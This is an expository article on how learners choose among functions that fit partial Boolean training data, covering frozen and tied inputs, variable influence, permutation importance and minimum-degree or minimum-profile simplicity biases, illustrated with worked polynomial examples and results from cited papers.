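# Interpolators under partial constraints: dependence on untested variables and selection by simplicity

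## What partial training data leave undecided

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm receives example inputs with their correct labels and adjusts a model, often a neural network, until the model reproduces those labels. A model that does well in training will usually do well on new inputs that resemble the training inputs. Sometimes, though, a whole region of possible inputs is missing from training, perhaps because one input variable had the same value in every example. Many functions then fit the examples perfectly but disagree about the missing region. It matters which of these functions a given learning algorithm produces, and whether that function depends on input variables that have no bearing on the correct label.

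The *target* is the function that gives the correct label for every possible input. The *training domain* is the part of the input space that the training examples come from, and the *unseen domain* is the rest. An *interpolator* is any function on the whole input space that equals the target on the training domain. There are usually a great many interpolators, and the target is one of them.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for logic and arithmetic, where almost any combination of symbols is a valid input and a data set rarely covers them all. A network may learn addition from numbers of limited length and then have to add longer ones. Or it may learn a voting rule from a polarized group of voters, in which some combinations of votes never occur, and then have to apply the rule to a group that isn't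 polarized.

Abbe and colleagues assume away two better-known difficulties, noise and a shortage of examples. When some labels are wrong, fitting every example exactly is a mistake. When examples are scarce, they leave gaps all over the domain that more examples of the same kind would fill. In this setting, the labels are correct, the algorithm sees every point of the training domain, and the model fits all of them, so more data from the same source would change nothing. Most of the experiments use 15 two-valued inputs so that every permitted combination can be generated (32,768 before any exclusions). The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* takes a similar view of noise-free learning, in which the aim is to describe all the hypotheses consistent with the examples before considering how to pick one.

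### An input frozen at one value

Each example has d variables, x1 to xd, each equal to +1 or -1. Suppose x1 = 1 in every training example. Then x1 is a *frozen variable*, and the unseen domain is the half of the input space where x1 = -1.

Write f for the target and let D be any function of the inputs whatsoever. Then

f + (1 - x1)D

is an interpolator. On the training domain 1 - x1 = 0, so the extra term vanishes and the output is the correct label, whatever D is. On the unseen domain the factor equals 2, and the extra term adds 2D to the output.

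The formula also produces every interpolator. Given any interpolator g, let D equal (g - f)/2 on the unseen domain and anything on the training domain. Then f + (1 - x1)D equals g.

Suppose the target is x2. Setting D = 0 gives x2, D = -x2 gives x1x2, and D = 1 gives x2 + 1 - x1. All three equal x2 in training, where x1 = 1, so they fit the data perfectly. At x1 = -1 they equal x2, -x2 and x2 + 2, so the second and third depend on x1 even though the target does not.

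The same form works when the inputs are real numbers, provided f and the interpolators are polynomials, because a polynomial that is zero whenever x1 = 1 has 1 - x1 as a factor. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) uses the form in that setting.

### Functions of two-valued inputs as polynomials

To compare interpolators, it helps to write them all in one format. Every function of inputs that equal +1 or -1 is a polynomial, and the lecture notes of O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, show how to build it. For each input pattern, multiply together simple factors that give 1 at that pattern and 0 at every other. For the pattern (-1, 1, -1) the product is

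(1 - x1)/2 · (1 + x2)/2 · (1 - x3)/2.

Multiply each such product by the function's value at its pattern, add everything up and expand. Any square disappears, since x² = 1 for both permitted values, so each remaining term is a number times a product of distinct variables. The majority vote of three voters, for example, comes out as

(x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2.

This polynomial is the function's *Fourier-Walsh expansion*, and each function has only one. O'Donnell proves uniqueness by counting. With n inputs there are 2^n patterns, so a function is a list of 2^n numbers. There are also 2^n products of distinct variables, counting the constant 1 as the empty product. These products are enough to build every function, and there are exactly as many of them as numbers in the list, so none is redundant.

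The *degree* of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, counting repeats. Polynomials on two-valued inputs need no repeated variables. Majority has degree 3 because its polynomial contains the term x1x2x3.

The coefficient of a product is the average, over all input patterns, of the function's value times that product, so someone who has seen only part of the input space can't compute it. Although each function has a unique expansion, partial data don't determine which function produced them.

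### One combination missing

In the frozen case, half the input space is missing from training, but a single missing combination is enough to cause the same problem. Suppose the target is x1x2 (parity, or XOR), which equals 1 when the two inputs agree and -1 when they differ, and the training data omit only the pattern (-1, -1). The function x1 + x2 - 1 matches the target on the other three patterns, but on (-1, -1) it gives -3 where the target gives 1.

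| x1 | x2 | In training? | x1x2 | x1 + x2 - 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | -1 | yes | -1 | -1 |
| -1 | 1 | yes | -1 | -1 |
| -1 | -1 | no | 1 | -3 |

The two functions agree on all three training patterns but give 1 and -3 on the fourth. A user who reads only the sign of the output, as a yes or a no, would get opposite answers from them.

The second formula follows from the constraint. In training, at least one of the two inputs equals 1, so (1 - x1)(1 - x2) = 0. Expanding gives 1 - x1 - x2 + x1x2 = 0, so x1x2 = x1 + x2 - 1. On the training domain, the product equals a linear expression in the two inputs.

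With just these two inputs, every interpolator has the form x1x2 + c(1 - x1)(1 - x2) for some number c. Its value at the missing pattern is v = 1 + 4c, and the coefficient of x1x2 in its expansion is (3 + v)/4. The target has c = 0, so v = 1 and the coefficient is 1. The interpolator x1 + x2 - 1 has c = -1, so v = -3 and the coefficient is 0. Since no training example contains v, the training data don't determine whether the model multiplies its inputs.

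Abbe and colleagues work through a version with majority voting, in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote -1. Adding (x3/2)(1 - x1)(1 - x2) to the majority polynomial changes nothing in training and cancels the three-way product, leaving

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 - x1x3 - x2x3)/2.

This polynomial has degree 2, while majority has degree 3. When voters 1 and 2 vote -1 and voter 3 votes +1, majority gives -1, but the degree-2 polynomial gives +1, matching voter 3's vote.

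### Constraints as polynomials equal to zero

In both examples, we write the restriction on the training data as a polynomial that equals zero on those data, then multiply it by any function. The polynomial is 1 - x1 for the frozen input and (1 - x1)(1 - x2) for the missing pair. If two inputs always have the same value in training, it is x1 - x2.

Sometimes the constraint on the training data is less obvious. In one experiment by Abbe and colleagues, the product of three inputs always equals 1 in training. On the training domain, therefore, x1x2 = x3, x2x3 = x1 and x1x3 = x2, so a target made entirely of two-way products exactly matches a function made of single variables.

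On two-valued inputs a single polynomial can always describe the training domain, namely the one that equals 0 at every training pattern and 1 at every unseen one. A list of simpler polynomials is often handier. If x1 and x2 are both frozen at 1, for instance, the pair 1 - x1 and 1 - x2 is easier to work with than the single polynomial 3 - x1 - x2 - x1x2, which is zero at the same patterns. Take any list v1, ..., vk whose members are all zero at every training pattern and not all zero at any unseen one. The interpolators are then

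f + D1v1 + ... + Dkvk,

with the multipliers D1 to Dk arbitrary. Algebraists call the set of all polynomials that are zero on a given set of points its *vanishing ideal*. "Ideal" just means that adding two members gives another member, and so does multiplying a member by any polynomial. Two functions fit the training data equally well exactly when their difference belongs to this set.

### Counting the freedom

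For two-valued inputs, a function is a list of 2^n numbers, one for each input pattern. The training data fix the entries for the patterns in the training domain and leave the others free. So the interpolators form a flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with one dimension for each unseen pattern. "Flat" means that any point on the straight line through two interpolators, such as their average, is also an interpolator.

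In the lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, Chan (2020) counts the functions on three bits that fit a partial set of labels. Three bits give 8 patterns, so with labels of +1 or -1 there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. Chan labels six of the patterns, leaving out 110 and 111, and four functions fit those labels. One returns +1 when exactly one bit is 1, and another returns +1 when the number of 1s is odd. Both are natural readings of the six labels, but they give 111 different labels.

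Chan's gap is the same missing pair, with a third input that can be 0 or 1. If each 1 is written as -1 and each 0 as +1, and outputs may be any real number, the interpolators form a plane because two values are missing. The four functions are the corners of a square in that plane. A label for 110 reduces the plane to a line, and a label for 111 then reduces the line to a point, which determines the function.

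Each new label in the unseen domain removes one dimension from the space of interpolators, while another label in the training domain removes none, since all interpolators already agree there. The number of dimensions grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, the space has 16,384 dimensions if one input is frozen and 8,192 if one pair of values is missing.

Training data can determine an output without labelling it directly. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, studied a row of binary cells in which each cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. That rule has eight entries, and Gray withheld all direct labels for one of them. Data covering a single time step leave the withheld outputs undetermined. Over two steps, however, a wrong value for a hidden cell produces wrong values in visible cells, and Gray's solver found roughly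 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns, enough to recover every hidden output.

A few examples from the unseen domain often seem to matter a lot, even in a large problem where they barely change the dimension count. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier findings that adding a tiny fraction of long examples can greatly improve a model's performance on long inputs. The paper suggests that training only on 3-digit addition may lead a model to ignore every later digit, and that a few 5-digit examples rule that solution out. This is consistent with the dimension count, which measures what remains possible. A few labels can exclude the particular interpolator that training was going to reach while leaving thousands of dimensions open.

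### Why test scores don't settle it

The standard way to check a model is to train it on some of the examples and test it on the rest. For a fixed model and N test examples, the Hoeffding inequality, which Chan states in the same lecture, guarantees that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(-2ε²N). With 1,000 test examples, the probability of a discrepancy of more than five percentage points is below 1.4 percent.

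The true error rate is the error rate on the distribution that supplied the test examples. If those examples came from the training domain, every interpolator scores perfectly on them, and a larger test set only adds evidence that their error rates there are equal.

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran the missing-pair task on Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Over five random seeds, the standard network scored 100 percent on the seen patterns and 0 percent on the unseen one. When they added an adjustable mask that steers the network towards combining the two relevant inputs, it scored 100 percent on both. The seen score was the same with and without the mask, so it is a poor guide to the unseen score. The result doesn't show that a network can find the right interpolator unaided, because they designed the mask knowing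 the target. On a three-bit majority task, the standard network again scored 100 percent on the seen patterns, but its unseen score averaged 60 percent with a standard deviation of 22 points, so changing the random seed was enough to change the interpolator.

No way of choosing among interpolators can do better overall without an assumption about the target. In Chan's example, any guess for the two missing labels makes 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes, in some order, across the four functions that could be the truth. The average is one wrong label out of two, whatever the guess. Chen and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for inputs held fixed in training. If error means the share of wrong labels, any two interpolators have the same average error over all the targets the data allow, so one that does better than another on some targets must do worse on others.

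### Assumptions that make the answer unique

Choosing among the interpolators therefore requires an assumption from outside the data, such as symmetry. If reversing the sign of every input leaves the label unchanged, then in the missing-pair example (-1, -1) must have the same label as (1, 1), which is 1, and x1x2 is the only interpolator left. For majority voting, the natural assumption is that reversing every vote reverses the winner, which gives the correct label for both missing patterns.

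Assuming that the two inputs are interchangeable does not determine the output for the missing pair, because swapping them leaves (-1, -1) unchanged. The same assumption is much stronger when one input is frozen. If all the inputs are interchangeable, any pattern with x1 = -1 and a +1 somewhere else is a rearrangement of a pattern in the training domain. Only the output for the pattern with every input at -1 is left undetermined, which reduces the number of free dimensions from 16,384 to one.

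Training data can refute a symmetry but can't confirm that it holds on the unseen domain. The three seen labels of x1x2 rule out the assumption that reversing both inputs reverses the label, since (1, -1) and (-1, 1) both have the label -1. They are consistent with the assumption that reversing both inputs leaves the label unchanged, but they also fit x1 + x2 - 1, which violates that assumption.

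Another kind of assumption fixes part of the function in advance. Chen and colleagues describe a linear classifier with known weights and an unknown offset. Training data from a restricted subspace determine the offset, and therefore the classifier's output on every input. If the weights are also unknown, the same data do not determine the slope of the boundary in directions outside the subspace.

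The most studied assumption in this work is a bound on degree. Suppose the training domain contains every pattern with at most r inputs equal to -1. Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one interpolator then has degree r or less. There are as many such patterns as products of at most r variables, so there is one equation for each unknown coefficient, and the equations always have a solution. The smallest interesting case is the missing pair, which has two inputs and r = 1. It has three seen patterns and three coefficients (for 1, x1 and x2), and the solution is x1 + x2 - 1.

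That answer is unique, but it is wrong if the target was x1x2. The error can be far larger than in this small example. Suppose the target is the product of 15 inputs and the training data contain every pattern with at most seven entries of -1. By a formula from the same work, the unique interpolator of degree 7 or less has an average squared error above 11 million over the whole space, although every correct label is +1 or -1.

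For other gaps, a quick test comes from a classical result. *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices* (2025) restates that a polynomial of degree k or less that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a 2^(-k) share of all patterns. Two interpolators can differ only on the unseen domain, so if that domain makes up less than a 2^(-k) share of the space, interpolators of degree k or less must be identical. A missing pair removes a quarter of the patterns, so limiting the degree to 1 guarantees uniqueness but limiting it to 2 doesn't.

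If x1 is fixed at 1 during training, half of the input patterns are missing, and the test guarantees nothing beyond constant functions. The polynomial 1 - x1 has degree 1, is zero on all the training data and is nonzero on the missing half. Any degree bound that permits single variables therefore also permits adding a multiple of this polynomial without changing the fit. For example, x2 and x2 + 1 - x1 both fit the training data and have degree 1, but only x2 ignores x1. Choosing between them requires a finer ranking, such as one that compares the sizes of coefficients degree by degree, or a fact about the training algorithm, such as a tendency to end at the smallest parameter values that fit.

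## What it means to depend on a variable the data never test

A function *depends on* x1 if there is at least one input, anywhere in the input space, at which changing only x1 changes the output. For example, x2 + 1 - x1 depends on x1, but the function x2 does not.

When each input is either 1 or −1, changing x1 means flipping its sign. The polynomial form of a function g can be written as g = A + x1B, where x1B collects the terms containing x1 and neither A nor B contains x1. Flipping x1 changes the output by 2B or −2B, so g does not depend on x1 only if B is zero everywhere. This happens only when every term containing x1 has coefficient 0.

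### Influence as the measure of dependence

In the lecture notes *Influence and Stability*, Bun (2022) calls a variable of a Boolean function pivotal at an input if flipping the variable changes the output. The variable's *influence* is the probability that it is pivotal at a random input. In a majority vote of three, a voter is pivotal when the other two disagree, so each voter has influence 1/2.

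When outputs can be any real number, the size of the change matters as well as its frequency. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) define a variable's influence as the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it. This equals the average of B², or a quarter of the mean squared change in output when the variable flips. If the outputs are +1 and -1, every change has size 2, so influence equals Bun's probability. In majority, the terms containing x1 are x1/2 and -x1x2x3/2, whose squared coefficients add up to 1/2. The influence of x1 is 1 in both x1x2 and x2 + 1 - x1, and 0 in x2.

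A "random input" has to come from some distribution. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines influence relative to a chosen distribution, which is uniform by default. *Near-Optimal UGC-hardness of Approximating Max k-CSP_R* (2015) uses a version that also works for inputs with more than two values. It defines a variable's influence as the variance of the output when that variable is redrawn and the others are held fixed, averaged over the values of the others. With uniform draws from +1 and -1, this again gives the average of B². But if x1 is redrawn from training data in which it is always 1, the variance is zero for every function, even one that depends heavily on x1. "Influence" below therefore means influence over the whole input space with uniform draws.

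### Why training data can't reveal dependence on a frozen variable

Each input pattern has a partner that differs from it only in x1. If x1 is frozen at 1, one member of each pair is in the training domain and the other is in the unseen domain. Changing x1 in any training input moves it out of the training domain, so the training labels provide no information about how that change should affect the output.

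Exactly one interpolator ignores x1. It gives each unseen pattern the same output as its partner, and its formula is the target's with x1 replaced by 1. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues call it the frozen function. All other interpolators depend on x1, and the influence of x1 on them can be any value above zero. Training algorithms don't pick interpolators at random, so they may still find the frozen function easily, but a perfect fit is not evidence that a model has learned it.

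Anyone who can run the trained model can flip x1 and see whether the output changes, without any labels. Judging whether the output *should* have changed requires labels or an assumption about the target.

### Frozen, tied and free variables

*Tied* variables, unlike a frozen variable, all vary in training but always satisfy some equation, such as x1 = x2. A *free* variable takes all its values in training, independently of the other inputs.

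In the experiment by Abbe and colleagues in which x0x1x2 = 1 throughout training, each of these three inputs takes both values and any two take all four combinations, so the restriction is visible only when all three are compared. Flipping any one of them turns the product into -1 and so leaves the training domain, just as flipping a frozen variable does. On that domain x0x1 and x2 are the same function, so it is equally correct to say that the function uses x0 and x1 or that it uses x2 alone. Which variables a function uses has a definite answer only if the function is defined on the whole input space.

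Even the ranking of the variables is undetermined. The target in that experiment is x0x1 - 1.25x1x2 + 1.5x0x2, which in training equals x2 - 1.25x0 + 1.5x1.

| Influence of | In the target | In the function of single variables |
|---|---|---|
| x0 | 3.25 | 1.56 |
| x1 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| x2 | 3.81 | 1.00 |

The target depends most on x2 and least on x1, while for the function of single variables this order is reversed. This happens because the tie exchanges each variable for the product of the other two, so a large coefficient on x1 alone corresponds to a large coefficient on x2x3, which doesn't contain x1.

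Researchers studying how to choose input variables encountered this problem in the 1990s. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives an example with five yes-or-no inputs, in which the fourth is always the opposite of the second and the fifth is always the opposite of the third. The label is the XOR of the first two. Of four existing definitions of relevance, one made every input relevant, one made none relevant, and two made only the first relevant. The paper proposed two grades of relevance. An input is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible predictor worse, and weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but improves prediction when added to some subset of the others. In the example, the first input is strongly relevant, the second and fourth are weakly relevant, and the third and fifth are irrelevant.

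The second and fourth inputs are each only weakly relevant because a predictor needs one of them but can use either. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) makes the same point about two copies of a useful input, either of which can count as the redundant one. Such ties are common. For example, a colour with four possible values usually enters a neural network as four inputs, of which one is 1 and the other three are 0, so any three of them determine the fourth.

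Under some ties, the training data still show part of a variable's effect. For example, suppose the target is x1x2 and the pattern (-1, -1) is missing from training. Flipping x1 while x2 = 1 stays inside the training domain and changes the label, so every interpolator depends on x1. The influence of x1 is (4 + (1 + v)²)/8, where v is the interpolator's output at the missing pattern. This is at least 1/2, but its exact value depends on v, which the training data don't determine.

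### Free variables and the averaging argument

The data test free variables thoroughly, but only inside the training domain, so a function that fits the data can still depend on a free variable in the wrong way outside it. Suppose the target is x2, x1 is frozen at 1 and x3 is free. The function x2 + (1 - x1)x3 equals x2 in training, where flipping x3 changes nothing. When x1 = -1, the function becomes x2 + 2x3, which depends more on the irrelevant input x3 than on x2.

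An argument in the 2024 work of Abbe and colleagues rules this out for some learners. The argument is part of a proof about the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The target depends on a few of the inputs, and the training data are restricted only on those inputs. The other inputs don't affect the target and are unrestricted in the data.

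If we average any interpolator g over all settings of the irrelevant inputs, holding the few relevant ones fixed, the resulting function still fits the training data. Changing a free variable in a training pattern gives another training pattern, and the label stays the same because the variable is irrelevant. So at each training pattern, every output in the average equals the correct label.

Averaging also deletes every term that contains an averaged variable, because a variable that is +1 half the time and -1 half the time averages to zero. The remaining coefficients don't change. Suppose the learner picks the interpolator with the smallest penalty, defined as a sum of squared coefficients, each multiplied by a positive weight. Deleting terms lowers this penalty, so the learner never picks an interpolator that contains an irrelevant free variable. For the random features model, the squared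 length of the output weights becomes a penalty of this form as the number of features grows. In the example, averaging x2 + x3 - x1x3 over x3 leaves x2, and with all weights equal to 1 the penalty falls from 3 to 1.

The argument fails for a frozen variable because averaging over x1 mixes each training output with an output from the unseen domain, and that unseen output can be anything. For example, averaging x2 + 1 - x1 over x1 gives x2 + 1, which reduces the complexity from 3 to 2 but is wrong by 1 on every training example.

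Putting x1 = 1 into the formula preserves the fit but can raise the cost. With equal weights, the interpolator (x2 + x1x2)/2 has a cost of 1/2. Setting x1 = 1 merges its two terms into x2, which has a cost of 1. Minimizing this cost therefore favors using x1, even though x1 carries no information in training.

### When a dependence is spurious

A complaint that a model has picked up a spurious dependence on x1 usually combines four claims:

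- The target ignores x1.
- The training data do not determine the effect of x1.
- A simpler interpolator ignores x1.
- The learned function depends on x1.

If all four claims hold, neither the task nor the data required the dependence, and a simpler function was available. From here on, a dependence is *spurious* if the learned function depends on an untested variable that the target ignores. This definition omits the claim about simplicity, which is the least reliable of the four and serves a different purpose.

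Training data with x1 frozen at 1 cannot support the assumption that the target ignores x1. If the target is x1x2, a model that learns x1x2 is right, and a model that learns x2 makes the reverse error of ignoring a variable that matters. The target can be written as A + x1B, where A and B do not depend on x1. A model that ignores x1 learns A + B, but the correct output at x1 = -1 is A - B. The squared error there is 4B², so the mean squared error over the unseen domain is four times the influence of x1 in the target.

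Abbe, Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the label is x2x3 when x1 = 1 and x3x4 when x1 = -1, and x2 is always 1 in training. They measure error as half the mean squared difference over the whole space. The interpolator that ignores x2 has an error of 1/2, while the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which uses x2, has an error of 1/4. The second has the lower error even though it hasn't learned what x2 does. It outputs 0, midway between +1 and -1, on every unseen pattern. The interpolator that ignores x2 is exactly right on half the unseen patterns and has the wrong sign on the rest, and squared error penalizes that more heavily than outputting 0 on all of them.

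The same example contains a hint that x2 matters. The target multiplies two neighbouring inputs whichever way the switch is set, whereas the interpolator that ignores x2 returns x3 in one case and x3x4 in the other. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a learner favouring short descriptions might exploit the target's regularity. Such a learner would still be relying on an assumption about the target, but a different one from "unvarying inputs don't matter".

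**The training data do not determine the effect of x1.** This can be partly checked. If two training inputs differ only in x1, their labels test its effect at those values of the other inputs. If x1 is constant in the data, there are no such pairs. Ties between inputs are harder to find, because an equation may involve any number of inputs, and even a free variable may have no matching pairs in a small sample of a large space. A lack of pairs also doesn't prove that the effect is undetermined. In Gray's experiment with rows of cells, labels two steps later determined outputs that had no direct label.

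When x1 is frozen at 1 in the data, substituting x1 = 1 into the target's formula always produces an interpolator that ignores x1. Whether this interpolator is simpler than the target depends on how simplicity is measured. The substitution never raises the degree, but it can raise the sum of squared coefficients, as it does for (x2 + x1x2)/2.

The learner must also be able to represent the simpler function. In *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, Kohavi and John (1997) describe a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and answers yes if the total exceeds zero, with no adjustable threshold. An input that always equals 1 is irrelevant under every definition they review, but this classifier needs it because the weight on that input serves as an adjustable threshold. Deleting it could make the training data impossible to fit.

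When variables are tied, a preference for simplicity can cause the spurious dependence. Suppose x0x1x2 = 1 in training and the target is x0x1. The lowest-degree interpolator is x2, the one variable the target ignores, so a learner that prefers low degree acquires a spurious dependence on x2. The claim about simplicity therefore determines whether a stronger preference for simple functions would have prevented a dependence, not whether that dependence is spurious.

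One can measure whether the learned function depends on x1, and sometimes it does. In one case constructed by Pushkin and colleagues, the correct label is always 1, but a model learns (2/5)x1 + 3/5.

### Spurious correlation and causal irrelevance

The more familiar term "spurious correlation" usually refers to an input that predicts the label in most but not all training examples. John and colleagues built a data set with an input that matches the label 75 percent of the time, although four other inputs determine the label completely. Three standard algorithms for learning decision trees put the misleading input at the root and produced less accurate trees than they did without it. In one experiment, a search that removed inputs one at a time cut the error from 18.8 percent to zero.

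That search could succeed because a quarter of the examples contradicted the misleading input, whereas no training example contradicts a dependence on a frozen variable. A frozen variable also can't correlate with the label, because it never varies. An input tied perfectly to a useful one does correlate with the label, but exactly as well as the useful one does, so held-out data from the same source can't distinguish them. Researchers working on image classifiers and language models call this situation underspecification.

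Dependence is also different from causation. A function depends on an argument if changing that argument can change its output, whereas causation concerns what would happen if somebody intervened in the world. A barometer reading doesn't cause a storm, and holding the needle still won't prevent one. But if the barometer is the only input, the best rule for predicting storms depends on its reading. The target can therefore depend on an input that has no causal effect on the outcome, and a model that uses such an input isn't making a mistake in the sense that matters here.

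### Testing a trained model

For two-valued inputs, the direct test is to flip x1 at every pattern, square each change in output, average the squares and divide by 4. This gives the influence exactly, and with 15 inputs it takes only 32,768 runs of the model. When x1 is frozen, flipping it in every training input is enough, because each pair of patterns that differ only in x1 has one member in the training set. This shortcut fails for a free variable. For example, flipping x3 at the training inputs of x2 + (1 - x1)x3 changes nothing, because the output depends on x3 only when x1 = -1.

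The coefficients contain the same information in more detail. Abbe and colleagues compute each one by multiplying the network's output by a product of inputs and averaging over all patterns, and they repeat this during training. The squared coefficients of the products that include x1 add up to its influence. The separate coefficients also show whether the network has learned, say, x1x2 or x2 + 1 - x1, two functions in which x1 has the same influence.

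A real-valued input has no single opposite value to flip to, so the tester redraws its value. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses an index equal to half the mean squared change in output when one input is redrawn independently of the others. The index is zero only if the model doesn't depend on that input over the range of values drawn. Redrawing a frozen variable from the training data returns the same value every time, which makes the index zero for any model, so the tester has to supply values that never occurred in training.

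Measuring the model's slope near the training inputs is less reliable. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model switches between outputs at a threshold far from the data, its slope at every observed point can be close to zero. For example, a model could be flat around x1 = 1 and still give a different output at x1 = -1.

### What shuffling measures when inputs are tied

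The most common test in practice is permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one input's values among the examples and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. When inputs are related, shuffling produces combinations that never occur. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a medical model has sex and pregnancy among its inputs, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

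They showed the effect in simulations with a known target, a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first five inputs had equal weights, and the first two were strongly correlated (0.9). For random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks, shuffling ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input with a larger weight. Linear models trained on the same data kept the correct order. They explained the difference with a smaller simulation, in which the label was x1 plus noise and x2 was irrelevant but correlated with x1. The forests nearly ignored x2 where there were data, but away from the data their predictions also varied with x2. Shuffling x2 moved many test points into that region.

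The resulting score is misleading as an account of what determines the label, which is why Hooker and Mentch advise against it. But it correctly shows that the forests respond to x2, in a part of the input space where there were no data to correct them. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a statistical test that detects permutation scores made unreliable by extrapolation. For the same reason, a warning from this test is useful to someone looking for spurious dependence.

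The usual repairs keep the test points close to the data. One repair redraws an input from values that are plausible given all the other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues do this after converting each input to a bell-curve scale, and they prove that, under an assumption about how the inputs are related, the new points have the same distribution as the originals. Another repair drops or shuffles an input and retrains the model. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they retrained the random forest after the shuffle, presumably because other inputs could stand in for it.

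These repairs change what the score measures, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) observes of the switch to conditional shuffling. They measure what an input adds to the information in the others. If x1 = x2 throughout training, x1 adds nothing, so its score is zero even for a model that uses x1 and ignores x2. The table shows a quarter of the mean squared change in output, starting from training inputs, for four functions that give identical outputs on the training data.

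| Function | Flip x1 only | Flip x2 only | Flip both | Redraw x1 given x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x1 - x2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four functions differ only when a single input is flipped, which leaves the training domain. Flipping both inputs stays inside it, so the joint effect must be the same for every interpolator. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends interpreting related inputs jointly. For exactly tied inputs, the data can determine only the joint effect, and how it is divided between x1 and x2 depends on the learner.

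## Simplicity criteria and the interpolator each one selects

If the data determine only the joint effect of two tied inputs, some property of the learner must determine how that effect is divided between them. A common hypothesis is that learners arrive at the simplest function that fits the data. But "simplest" has several exact definitions, and they select different functions even on problems with two inputs.

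### Lowest degree

A *minimum-degree interpolator* is an interpolator of the lowest possible degree. There are often many. For example, if the target is x2 and x1 is frozen at 1, then x2 + c(1 - x1) is a minimum-degree interpolator for every number c.

Pushkin and colleagues give an example with real-valued inputs. The target is f = x2² + x2 + 1, and x1 = 1 throughout training. No interpolator has degree below 2, and f + (x1 - 1)D has degree 2 whenever D has degree at most 1. With two inputs, D = a + bx1 + cx2, so three numbers remain free. Here are four of the tied functions:

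| D | Interpolator | Output at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | Output at x1 = 3, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x2² + x2 + 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x2 | x2² + x1x2 + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| x1 + 1 | x1² + x2² + x2 | 3 | 11 |
| -1 | x2² + x2 + 2 - x1 | 3 | 1 |

Only D = 0 gives a function that ignores x1, so the lowest-degree criterion doesn't determine whether the chosen function depends on x1. Experiments are needed to find out which of the tied functions a trained model reaches.

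### Degree profile

Abbe and colleagues use a finer ranking, based on the *degree profile*. For a function written as a polynomial, the degree profile lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down to the constant. The majority of three votes, (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2, has one degree-3 term with coefficient -1/2, no degree-2 terms, three degree-1 terms with coefficient 1/2 each, and no constant term, so its profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0).

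To compare two profiles, read them from the left and stop at the first difference. The function with the smaller number there has the smaller profile, however large its later entries are. A function of lower degree always has a smaller profile, because its list has a zero where the other function has its first positive number. The profile also separates functions of equal degree. In an example from the same work, the target is x1x2 + x1x3x4 and x1 is frozen at 1:

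| Interpolator | Degree 4 | Degree 3 | Degree 2 | Degree 1 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 + x1x3x4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1x2 + x3x4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 + x3x4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two both have the lowest possible degree, 2. The third has the smaller profile because it replaces x1x2 with x2.

Abbe and colleagues use "min-degree interpolator" for the interpolator with the smallest profile, but Pushkin and colleagues, who include Abbe, use it for any interpolator of lowest degree. The claim that a model learns a min-degree interpolator is therefore much weaker in the second paper, where it allows the model to depend on a frozen input. From here on, *minimum-profile interpolator* means the interpolator with the smallest profile.

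### Why the smallest profile is unique

On two-valued inputs, exactly one interpolator has the smallest profile. Suppose there were two, g and h. Their average is also an interpolator. If some product has coefficient a in g and b in h, its coefficient in the average is (a + b)/2, and

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 - ((a - b)/2)².

Since g and h have equal profiles, summing this over all products of one degree shows that the average's entry for that degree is the entry g and h share, minus the sum of ((a - b)/2)² over those products. If g and h are different functions, there is a highest degree at which their coefficients differ. The average has the same entries as g above that degree and a strictly smaller entry at that degree. Its profile is therefore smaller than g's, which contradicts the assumption that g's was the smallest.

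The same argument fails for lowest degree because the average of two functions of degree 2 usually also has degree 2. Without a strictly lower degree, there is no contradiction.

A smallest profile always exists, because we can minimize the sum at the highest degree first, then the sum at the next degree among the functions that remain, and so on. For real-valued inputs, the size of a coefficient depends on the family of polynomials in which we write the function, so we must choose a family before comparing profiles. Pushkin and colleagues report coefficients for Hermite polynomials instead of plain powers, but they could use either because they only need the degree, which is the same in both families.

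### Majority with one pair of votes missing

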